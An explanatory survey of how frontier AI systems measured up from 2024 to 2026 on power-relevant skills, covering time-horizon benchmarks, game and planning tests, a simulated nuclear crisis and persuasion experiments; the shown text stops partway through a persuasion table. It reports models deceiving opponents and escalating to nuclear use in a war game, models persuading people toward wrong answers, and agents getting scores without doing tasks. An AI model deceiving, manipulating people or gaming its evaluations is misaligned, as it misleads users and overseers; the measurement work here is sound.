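# Where frontier AI systems stood from 2024 to 2026 on capabilities that could give power

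## What is being measured, and against whom

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The leading ones are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can write prose and code and issue commands to other software. Between 2024 and 2026, developers, government institutes and independent researchers tested them on a growing range of tasks, from exam questions to software projects that would take a skilled person days. Some of those tests concern power-relevant capabilities, which are skills that could help a person, a company, a government or an AI system acting on its own account gain money, access, influence or further capability.

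Seven skills fit that description well. Strategic reasoning helps achieve long-term goals despite opposition. Persuasion wins support and changes what people do. Hacking gives access to other people's computers, data and money. Research produces new technology, including weapons and surveillance. Paid work earns income for tasks that a client or employer has already specified, whereas making money also requires finding the opportunity and keeping the proceeds. AI development can improve all the other skills. The list is based on the six "cognitive superpowers" in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* lists these as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

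Having such a skill does not by itself amount to having power. In his review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. The same doubt applies to any single skill.

### Models, agents and benchmarks

A model on its own takes an input and returns an output. An agent is a model set up to use tools to take many actions in a row, such as running code or browsing the web. The software that connects the model to its tools is called the scaffold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI testing organisation METR, mostly used a very simple scaffold. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. For a model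 that handled tools badly, the paper used a more elaborate scaffold. It had the model draft a plan, propose three commands that followed the plan and three that ignored it, and score each command twice. The scaffold then ran the command with the highest average score.

A test score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (artificial general intelligence), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI with human cognition, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including its tools. They acknowledge the awkward implication that a person would seem to become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. This matters little for questions of power, since anyone who uses such a system will leave its tools on.

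A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. It is saturated when the best systems all score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 widely used text benchmarks and found that a benchmark's age and size strongly predicted saturation, while keeping the test questions private, a common precaution, made little difference. A near-perfect score on a saturated benchmark gives only a lower bound on a system's ability, because the test has no harder questions to measure what else the system can do.

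### Three comparators

Calling a system "superhuman" means little unless we know which humans it is being compared with. Three groups matter here: ordinary professionals, who do the work for a living; the best individuals, who are the few people at the top of a field; and the best organisations, which combine many people with money, equipment, records and authority, and so can do things that no member could do alone. Bostrom set a higher bar, counting a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

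An experiment by Kwa and colleagues shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. They took real problems from one of METR's own code repositories and timed both the staff who maintained the code and skilled outside contractors who were new to it. On one problem a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both fixes were good enough to use as they stood. Across the problems with a time for both groups, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. An agent that fixed the first problem in 20 minutes would be four times as fast as the contractor, which could fairly be called superhuman speed, but would take four times as long as the maintainer. The maintainer need not be more gifted than the contractor, because much of the difference is context, meaning what people know about a job from having done it before. A good organisation has a great deal of this knowledge.

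Published tests compare AI systems with many different groups of people. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes "a well-educated adult" as its standard. Either choice suits a study of general cognition, but both set a low bar for hacking or mathematical research, which most adults have never attempted. A system could outscore 99% of such a sample and still be no use to a professional team. The word "expert" is also vague. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them, because readers otherwise cannot tell what kind of expert the system matched.

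The conditions have to match too. Burnell and colleagues want people and systems to have the same instructions, response format and access to tools. This is hard to arrange. In the METR study, people attempting one set of eight-hour research tasks could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores, while the rules for most of the other tasks forbade such help.

### The ladder of evidence

Evidence about a skill such as hacking comes in grades. In a knowledge test, the AI system answers questions about computer security. In a self-contained task, it looks for the flaw in a single program. In a simulated environment, it tries to break into a mock company network. A field study measures AI use in real work, such as security staff checking their employer's own systems. The highest grade is a result against live opposition, where defenders notice the intrusion and try to stop it. Scores can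 drop at each step up, for different reasons each time.

Exams work for people because someone who passes the bar exam, for example, can usually do other things that lawyers do. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) makes this point and adds that nothing guarantees the same correlation for a model like OpenAI's GPT-4, which reached human-level scores on the bar exam and college entrance tests. The questions, or near copies of them, may also have been in a model's training data.

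Self-contained tasks partly remove that shortcut, but they are less messy than real work. Kwa and colleagues list ways their own tasks differ from real ones: a program can score every task, few tasks involve a scarce resource, single mistakes rarely do lasting harm, the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it, and no other agents take part. The researchers rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length alone would predict. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. However, agents improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the less messy ones between 2023 and 2025. The researchers had also picked factors that looked hard for the models of the day, so the penalty may not apply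 to later models.

Real work also depends on context and is judged by people. One of the METR repository problems required adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer could do this in under five minutes, but three models from 2024 failed to complete it in any of 30 runs. The same models could reliably fix a data pipeline that was missing a folder. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of regularly updated measurements, reports that agents do substantially worse when they are scored on the whole result rather than only on what a program can check. Some faults may appear only in use; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives reliance on outdated information as an example. In field studies, people usually work alongside the system. Such studies measure uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than without it, and a system can give a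 lot of uplift while being unable to do the job alone.

An opponent makes a task harder by looking for whatever the system does badly. One blunder can throw away a good position in chess, an intrusion or a negotiation. Very few automatically scored benchmarks can reproduce this, so strong results against live opposition deserve more weight than equally strong results without it.

Tests can also understate what a model can do. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, better scaffolds and larger budgets, and Kwa and colleagues found that it can make a very large difference. They spent two to three engineer-weeks on each of two models and gave the rest the same scaffolds with minor changes at most, so they describe their results as a reasonable lower bound. Their budgets were also small. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth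 of what a human expert would have charged, at an assumed $143.61 an hour. They could have spent more, for example by running many attempts and keeping the best, but letting one agent run longer would not have helped much, because most models stopped improving well before they reached their limits. A failure under a weak set-up is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a skill. Successes need checking too, because agents sometimes get the score without doing the task, so METR has human reviewers examine suspicious runs.

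### Time horizon

Percentage scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare, and a benchmark stops being useful once it saturates. METR therefore measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. It doesn't measure how long the system itself runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

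The calculation starts with people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent on every task several times, records successes and failures, and fits a curve for the probability of success p:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the agent's 50% horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. The base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so the formula assumes that going from one hour to two adds as much difficulty as going from ten to twenty. The slope b sets how quickly success falls with each doubling of t.

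A hypothetical agent with h = 16 hours and b = 0.6 would succeed on about 77% of 4-hour tasks, which are two doublings below the horizon (0.6 × 2 = 1.2), and on about 23% of 64-hour tasks, which are two doublings above it. For 80% success, b times the number of doublings below the horizon has to reach 1.39. That takes 2.3 doublings, so the agent's 80% horizon is about 3.2 hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Similarly, real agents in the METR data had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

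Extending the same curve would put the 99% horizon just under five minutes, but that estimate is unreliable. METR does not report 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more tasks and would be very sensitive to faulty ones. The curve also assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, and this assumption is weak in just this range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped it and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose almost evenly elsewhere, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

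A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human baseline is uncertain. When Kwa and colleagues applied the method to their own testers, whom they paid for up to eight hours a task, the human horizon came out at about 1.5 hours. They considered this artificially low because the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to another task. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change the estimated doubling time. Because the comparison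 is with newcomers, METR advises reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or freelancer in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. It expects horizons in other fields to differ by orders of magnitude.

This measure saturates like any other. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the task set had too few long tasks that the model could still fail. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warned that measurement was becoming harder. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) put benchmark-based 80% horizons at 33 times the one OpenAI saw in its own work.

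### Five ratings

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, a scale for comparing AI systems with people. As *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) restates it, a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Estimating percentiles requires large samples of skilled people, which few studies of hacking or strategy can recruit, so the ratings below use named groups instead.

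| Rating | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| Above the best individuals | The system beats the strongest people in the field at the same task under comparable conditions |
| Level with the best individuals | Its results fall within the range of those people |
| Level with professionals | It does about as well as people who do the work for a living |
| Below professionals | Such people do clearly better |
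| Not fairly measured | No test puts the system and a suitable human group under comparable conditions, or the test is saturated or the elicitation too weak to settle the matter |

A rating applies only to the kind of task tested and the group of people used for comparison, so one system can be above the best individuals on self-contained tasks and below professionals at work in the field. The top rating is the least certain. Burnell and colleagues note that it is hard to quantify the uncertainty around a sample's maximum, and a claim to have beaten the best people depends heavily on who took part. There is no row for organisations because a comparison with a company or an intelligence service involves budgets and legal powers as well as skill, and has to name the organisation.

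An unfair comparison between humans and models doesn't show which is better. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of claims about language-understanding benchmarks, found no real evidence that the models of its day were superhuman. It also said that, without properly designed comparisons, nobody could claim that humans were still better.

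## Strategic reasoning and long-range planning

Strategic reasoning means choosing actions in light of how others will respond. For example, a company that cuts its prices has to guess whether its rival will match them. Long-range planning means keeping a goal over many steps and revising the plan when events go against it. A person can be good at one and poor at the other. Someone who bluffs well, for instance, may be bad at planning a month ahead.

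Neither skill is the same as solving a hard puzzle. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles*, a benchmark from a research group that tracks AI progress, consists of 100 new chess positions, each with a single best move as judged by the chess program Stockfish. A model that finds the move has calculated well, but it hasn't had to carry a plan through a whole game or work out what a particular opponent believes. The expected value of an action a shows where the extra difficulty lies:

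V(a) = Σ P(r | a) × U(a, r)

The sum runs over the possible responses r, where P is the chance of each response and U is how good the result would be. In a puzzle the rules determine the responses, so the solver only has to work out U. In strategy P is uncertain, and the opponent may be trying to keep it uncertain. Suppose a threat gains 10 points if the rival backs down and loses 30 if the rival retaliates. The threat is worth making only if the rival is more than 75% likely to back down, and that likelihood can't be found by calculating U.

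### Game champions and general agents

Computers passed the best humans at several strategy games long before language models could play them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Engineers built each system for one game. The rules were exact, so the programs could simulate future moves accurately, and AlphaGo and Pluribus could also easily practise against copies of themselves.

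Two-player games in which one side wins exactly what the other loses are also easier for a program because they have a strategy that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. A program that gets close to this strategy does not need a model of its opponent. A trade dispute has no such strategy, because both sides can gain or lose together and the right move depends on who the other side is.

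The board game Diplomacy is closer to that situation. Seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and their promises are not binding. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) notes that programs had already reached superhuman performance in versions without communication. In 2022, Meta's Cicero played the full game in an online league. Over 40 games, it scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. A separate planning program chose Cicero's moves and its language model wrote messages to suit them, so its results are weak evidence about whether a language model can plan.

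Chess shows how far general language models can lag behind specialised systems. In April 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed top language-model ratings of 1,810 and 1,869 on two versions of a chess leaderboard. If that scale matches the one used for people, these are the ratings of a good club player. The grandmaster title requires 2,500, and specialised chess programs play far better than any human. A general agent could win by running a chess program such as Stockfish as a tool, but no comparable program exists for mergers or wars.

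### Planning without an opponent

The recent evidence on general agents is strongest for planning alone, and it changed a great deal during 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to find out by trial what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The benchmark's creator, Chollet (2026), reported that people could solve every game while frontier models scored below 1% in March. That spring, ddxgz's blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* relayed scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

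The two scaffolds differed in what the model could remember. In the standard one, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The other preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and condensed older material when the conversation grew long. At the "low" setting for reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard scaffold and 98.0% with the other. Much of what looked like weak planning was therefore a failure to retain earlier work. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a community-built system called Tycho, which keeps one growing conversation per game, had already scored 100% in July, though on the public games, which developers can study in advance.

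ARC Prize compared Astra with about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who finished it. Astra at its highest effort used fewer actions on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This baseline was easier to beat than the original one, which was the second-best human on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the original gave too much weight to lucky runs. Astra therefore beat typical people at games new to both, but the comparison does not show that it could beat the best puzzle solvers. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals. Some contain guards and patrols, but these do not adapt to the player.

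Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, requires more persistence. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model normally plays the opening segment ten times, keeping notes as it goes. The first eight attempts are for learning, and the model's score is the number of objectives it completes, out of 21, in the better of the last two.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published in July, found no improvement even over 30 attempts. The models mishandled "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. An expert took about 0.6 fatigue a round and random play took 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1, which gave them about half as many rounds a day as the expert. They also kept returning to similar decks, although the strongest deck might score twice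 as much as the weakest. Both are failures of planning, because the models used up resources they would need later and wasted attempts they could have used to experiment.

Then GPT-6 Astra found a card that let it bypass much of the game. It got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's page on Benjamin Ou, one of the researchers behind the benchmark. The best human tester had used the same card, so this was legitimate and arguably good strategy. But attempts that relied on the card were a poor test of the skills needed for the rest of the game, and Epoch AI banned it. Epoch AI now reports that frontier models score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best of the 13 human testers, who had varied experience and were recruited through the researchers' own networks.

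Models have also begun to learn from practice. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten attempts than with two. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten attempts. The paper's comparison may overstate how much people learn, because the researchers measured people's improvement against their first two attempts, which people knew would not count, whereas the models' starting scores came from separate runs in which every attempt counted.

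Top human players are much better than frontier models at Slay the Spire, a video game in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting a series of enemies. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that frontier models went in six months from struggling to finish the game to winning over 90% of runs at the base difficulty, where Astra won 98%. At the hardest difficulty, Astra won 17% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Memorised advice does not fully explain the models' results, because Astra also won 35% of runs at the hardest setting of a sequel released in 2026. That setting is easier than the original's hardest, and top players win about 95% of runs there.

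A gap of that size can come from a small difference in reliability. If a run has 50 decisions, any one of which can lose the game, a player who gets each right 99.7% of the time wins about 86% of runs, and one who gets each right 96.5% of the time wins about 17%. Real runs leave more room for mistakes, but errors still add up, which is why a model can look expert on any given turn and still lose most long games. Small errors add up in the same way in simulated businesses and in long projects outside games.

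Games leave out a common cause of failure in real projects, which is that clients keep sending messages after the work has begun. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* says that earlier models sometimes mistook a steering message for a new goal and lost sight of the original request. It describes Astra as better at incorporating such messages, but this is OpenAI's account of its own product.

### Models against models

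In 2025, Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle launched Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform where models play games against one another, starting with chess. Chessdom reported that models received the position as text, without tools or any check that their moves were legal, and that each pair played at least 40 matches. OpenAI's o3 won the accompanying exhibition. This format tests whether models can follow the rules as well as how strategically they play, since a model can lose by misreading the board.

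Chess players can see the whole game, and Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* gives this as the reason for adding two-player poker and Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves among them by talking and voting. Google reports that models could spot contradictions between a player's public claims and votes, and use them to build agreement with teammates. This is partly persuasion, but it also requires reasoning about what other players know. In early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led all the rankings, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*.

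Such rankings show which model is better, but not how good any of them is. If every model had the same blind spot, none would lose points for it, but a competent human might exploit it and win easily.

Poker results also depend on luck. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* had 17 models play 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, or roughly 11,800 hands per model if they shared the seats evenly. It is reasonable to assume a standard deviation of about 90 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands in no-limit poker. Each model's average would then have a standard error of about 8 big blinds per 100 hands, unless the scoring corrected for the luck of the deal. That is more than the roughly 5 big blinds per 100 hands by which Pluribus beat its professional opponents. A tournament of this size can therefore identify a terrible player but can't reliably distinguish good players from excellent ones.

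### Negotiation

In a negotiation, both sides usually prefer a deal to no deal but disagree about its terms. A good negotiator therefore has to find terms that leave both sides better off and get a large share of the gain.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes the largest experiment, an MIT-led competition in which participants wrote and refined instructions for language-model agents. The organisers then ran about 120,000 negotiations between those agents across several scenarios. The paper concludes that established theories of human negotiation remain useful for these agents but do not cover everything that happens when two of them negotiate. Because the competition compared instructions, an agent's success may reflect the skill of the person who wrote them rather than the model's.

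A system that wins one-to-one negotiations can still do badly in a market. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) ran a tournament among nine kinds of software negotiator, from simple rule-followers to systems that had learned by trial and error. One learned system had trained only on isolated negotiations, and its rate of completed deals collapsed when it had to compete with rivals for a limited number of customers. A version trained against rivals avoided the collapse but failed instead because the values it received in use did not match those it had seen in training. An extension of the tournament included nine language-model agents.

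In these competitions, agents bargained with other agents, and no human owner's money was at stake. The results therefore cannot show how much a person would gain by sending an agent to bargain, or how much someone with a weaker agent would lose to someone with a stronger one. The effect of agent strength matters more for power than most game results, because if stronger models do win better terms, people who can afford them would gain a little on every transaction. Measuring these effects would take real trades, with stronger and weaker agents assigned to people at random.

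### Simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, built a crisis game in which two AI models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. He tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Random accidents sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected player knew that an accident had happened. The 21 games, three of them between copies of the same model, lasted 329 turns in all.

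| Model | Wins and losses, no deadline | Wins and losses, with deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% |

GPT-5.2 was restrained when it had no deadline, and its rivals came to treat escalation against it as safe. With a deadline, it escalated sharply and won most of its games. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident worsened an already extreme choice. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. Threats mostly failed, with opponents de-escalating after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. With the payoffs in the earlier example, a threat that works 25% of the time loses 20 points on average.

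Payne sees sophisticated reasoning here, and the transcripts do contain shrewd readings of opponents. But they are weak evidence of skill against human leaders. The winners beat other models, which may share odd habits that people lack, and losing had no consequences outside the game. Payne cites an earlier study of a US–China scenario in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts. Steady escalation that defeats GPT-5.2 might start a war that both sides lose if it were used against a frightened human government.

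The game's design prompted some of the behaviour. Payne describes the deception as spontaneous, but the game had models choose a signal and an action separately, which invites them to make the two differ, and instructed them to assess credibility every turn. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the story. GPT-5.2's record without a deadline comes from four games against other models. Much stronger models had appeared by December 2026.

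### A hard case for the claim

Those limits matter less for the narrower question of whether models can handle a long game (Payne's lasted up to 40 turns), hidden intentions and an opponent whose behaviour changes. Models that are good strategists in general should be able to handle all three.

At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. It acted more aggressively than it had announced 70% of the time in the middle range and 60% of the time at high levels. Its opponents could see this in the record of past moves but failed to adjust. Against GPT-5.2, Claude made the opposite mistake and read too much into past moves. Claude had a commanding lead with one turn left before a deadline. It took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve, forecast a nuclear demonstration, and lost when GPT-5.2 made a full strategic threat instead.

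In one of Payne's examples, the outcome makes Gemini's forecast look worse than it was. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might hide a real strike, but it forecast only a nuclear threat, and all-out war followed. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, which was fairly close to the forecast, and the accident rule turned that choice into war.

A separate project, LLM Skirmish, had models write programs to fight each other in a strategy game, then revise the programs between rounds. Gemini 3 Pro won 71% of its first-round matches but then struggled to use information from earlier rounds, while Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving. Models of that generation could adapt to earlier results, but not reliably.

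So the claim does not hold in general for the models of early 2026. They could describe an opponent, mislead it and exploit a fixed habit, but they often did not adapt in time when the habit changed. The later gains at Earthborne Rangers suggest that this weakness may have shrunk, but they are not conclusive because a board game's rules don't change. A lesson from the third attempt still applies on the ninth, whereas a good opponent notices what the other side has learned and changes its play so that the lesson no longer applies.

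### Rating

Strategic reasoning against people who adapt is rated "not fairly measured". By late 2026, frontier AI systems were better than typical members of the public at long-range planning in self-contained games, but still clearly worse than the best individuals when the game was long and unforgiving.

The missing comparisons are between general models and skilled people. Rating the models as poker players would require them to play many thousands of hands against professionals without help from specialised poker software. In Diplomacy, a successor to the Cicero trial would need a language model to choose its own moves against experienced players. Negotiation tests would need to pit models against professional buyers and sellers. Payne's game would be the easiest to extend, because diplomats and military officers could take one of the two seats under the same rules.

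## Persuasion

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) defines persuasion as a deliberate attempt to influence beliefs, attitudes or intentions through communication. Persuasion excludes force and threats. It differs from strategy, which involves predicting how other people will respond, because a persuader tries to change the response. It also differs from bargaining, in which the parties can change the terms on offer as well as each other's minds.

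Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Most experiments measure only how much people's views change, so a change produced by false claims counts as much as one produced by true claims.

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that liking a message and being persuaded by it often go together, but that a better-liked message does not necessarily shift attitudes. Counting rhetorical techniques doesn't show whether attitudes shifted either. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 everyday conversations and found a persuasive technique, such as an appeal to logic, in 7,654 of the 7,657 model replies they examined. They found one in 63.4% of human replies to the same questions on Reddit. Models also played the users, so these results describe how models write but don't show whether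 they convince anyone.

The ability to persuade is also separate from the ability to reach people. Even a brilliant argument has no effect if nobody sees it, and getting it seen takes money, an audience or control of a platform.

### How to read an effect

In the standard experiment, people say how much they agree with a proposition. Researchers then assign them at random to talk to a model, to hear a human make the same case, or to do something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone rates their agreement again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the difference between the model group and the unrelated-task group is the model's effect. Comparing the model group with the human group shows whether a person would have been as persuasive.

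Researchers usually report persuasive effects in percentage points, which can mean two things. Some studies measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, where an effect of 10 points means that the average answer moved by 10. Everyone may have moved a little, or a tenth of the group may have swung from one end to the other. Other studies count supporters, so 10 points means 10 more supporters in every hundred people. The same conversations can produce a much larger number by the second method, because someone who moves from "neutral" to "slightly agree" counts as a new supporter.

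### Models against people

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person defended an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the conditions, the opponent saw the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

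Two widely quoted numbers from this experiment are easy to misread. The odds that people agreed more with their opponent were 81.2% higher when they debated GPT-4 with personal data than when they debated a human without it. This is an increase in odds, not probability. If 30% of people reached some level of agreement after debating a human, about 44% would do so after debating GPT-4, not 54%. The second number, 64.4%, expresses the same result as a probability, since odds of 1.812 to 1 equal 64.4%. It is how often GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human when the two were not equally persuasive, not the share of people whose minds it changed.

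The human opponents were a weak baseline. They were ordinary participants with no reward for winning, and people who debated them tended to become more attached to the side they had been assigned. Without personal data, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than these opponents. The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected p-value is 0.07, so the experiment can't establish that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive.

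*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with humans who were paid for persuading successfully, which makes the comparison fairer than one with unpaid humans. Participants took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers to each question, and earned money for correct answers. In a chat window, the model or a human persuader pushed them towards either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random.

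| Persuader's goal | Quiz takers who chose the persuader's answer: Claude | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Both together | 67.5% | 59.9% |

The bottom row understates the gap. Because chance decided which answer the persuader had to defend, quiz takers who ignored the chat would still have agreed with the persuader about 50% of the time. Claude therefore raised agreement about 17.5 points above that baseline, and the humans raised it about 10. Claude's advantage was largest when it was misleading people. The advantage shrank over the course of the quiz because Claude's influence fell and the humans' did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that quiz takers had noticed how unreliable Claude was. The human persuaders were motivated, but they came from an online survey panel and did not persuade people for a living.

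### Why the average was zero

In contrast to these two results, a meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. It pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The pooled effect was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, where a standard deviation is the typical spread between people's answers. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. No single factor accounted for this variation, but the model, the format and the subject together explained about 82% of it. That estimate is fragile because it rests on three factors and only 12 data points.

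The mix of studies in the pool explains much of the null result. About 40% of the participants came from studies of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 in which people read one message instead of having a conversation. Another 48% came from a single paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). One of its experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet's arguments for three policies with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and found them equally persuasive. The Salvi and Liu experiments supplied fewer than a tenth of the participants. The search for studies also ended in May 2025, so the average describes old models, mostly tested in formats that are weak for persuasion.

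Newer models have since been more persuasive than the advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in all. In the first, in August 2025, four models argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. They produced 20.3 extra supporters per hundred people, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. The models gained 13.6 points when they argued against a higher minimum wage. The human video for that issue failed to display, so the paper used an adjusted estimate of 5.9 points from an earlier study for comparison.

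The second experiment, in November 2025, had no human group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 18.7 points, GPT-5 gained 15.6, Gemini 3 gained 14.7 and Grok 4 gained 11.8. The developers ranked in much the same order in both experiments, although the margins of error overlap.

A chat is longer and more interactive than an advertisement. The typical participant in the first experiment read 614 words from the chatbot and typed 68 in reply, which takes several minutes, while the video lasted a minute at most. The comparison is still useful for a campaign deciding how to spend its money, since a human volunteer for every voter is expensive and a chatbot is cheap. But it favours the model as a measure of skill. A trained canvasser given the same few minutes might do as well or better, and none of these experiments included one.

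### What makes a model persuasive

The largest experiments had no human persuaders because they tested what makes one model more persuasive than another. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and participants gave their views on a scale from 0 to 100.

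Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text, when developers shape how it behaves. The researchers tried two kinds aimed at persuasion. The first trained the model to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations, which made no significant difference. The second used a separate model, called a reward model, to predict how persuasive each of a dozen or more draft replies would be, and sent the one it rated highest.

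| Change | Gain in points (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) instead of an older one (August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Reward model picking the replies of open Llama models | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Reward model picking the replies of developers' own finished models | 0.6 |
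| Personal data about the listener | 0.4 |

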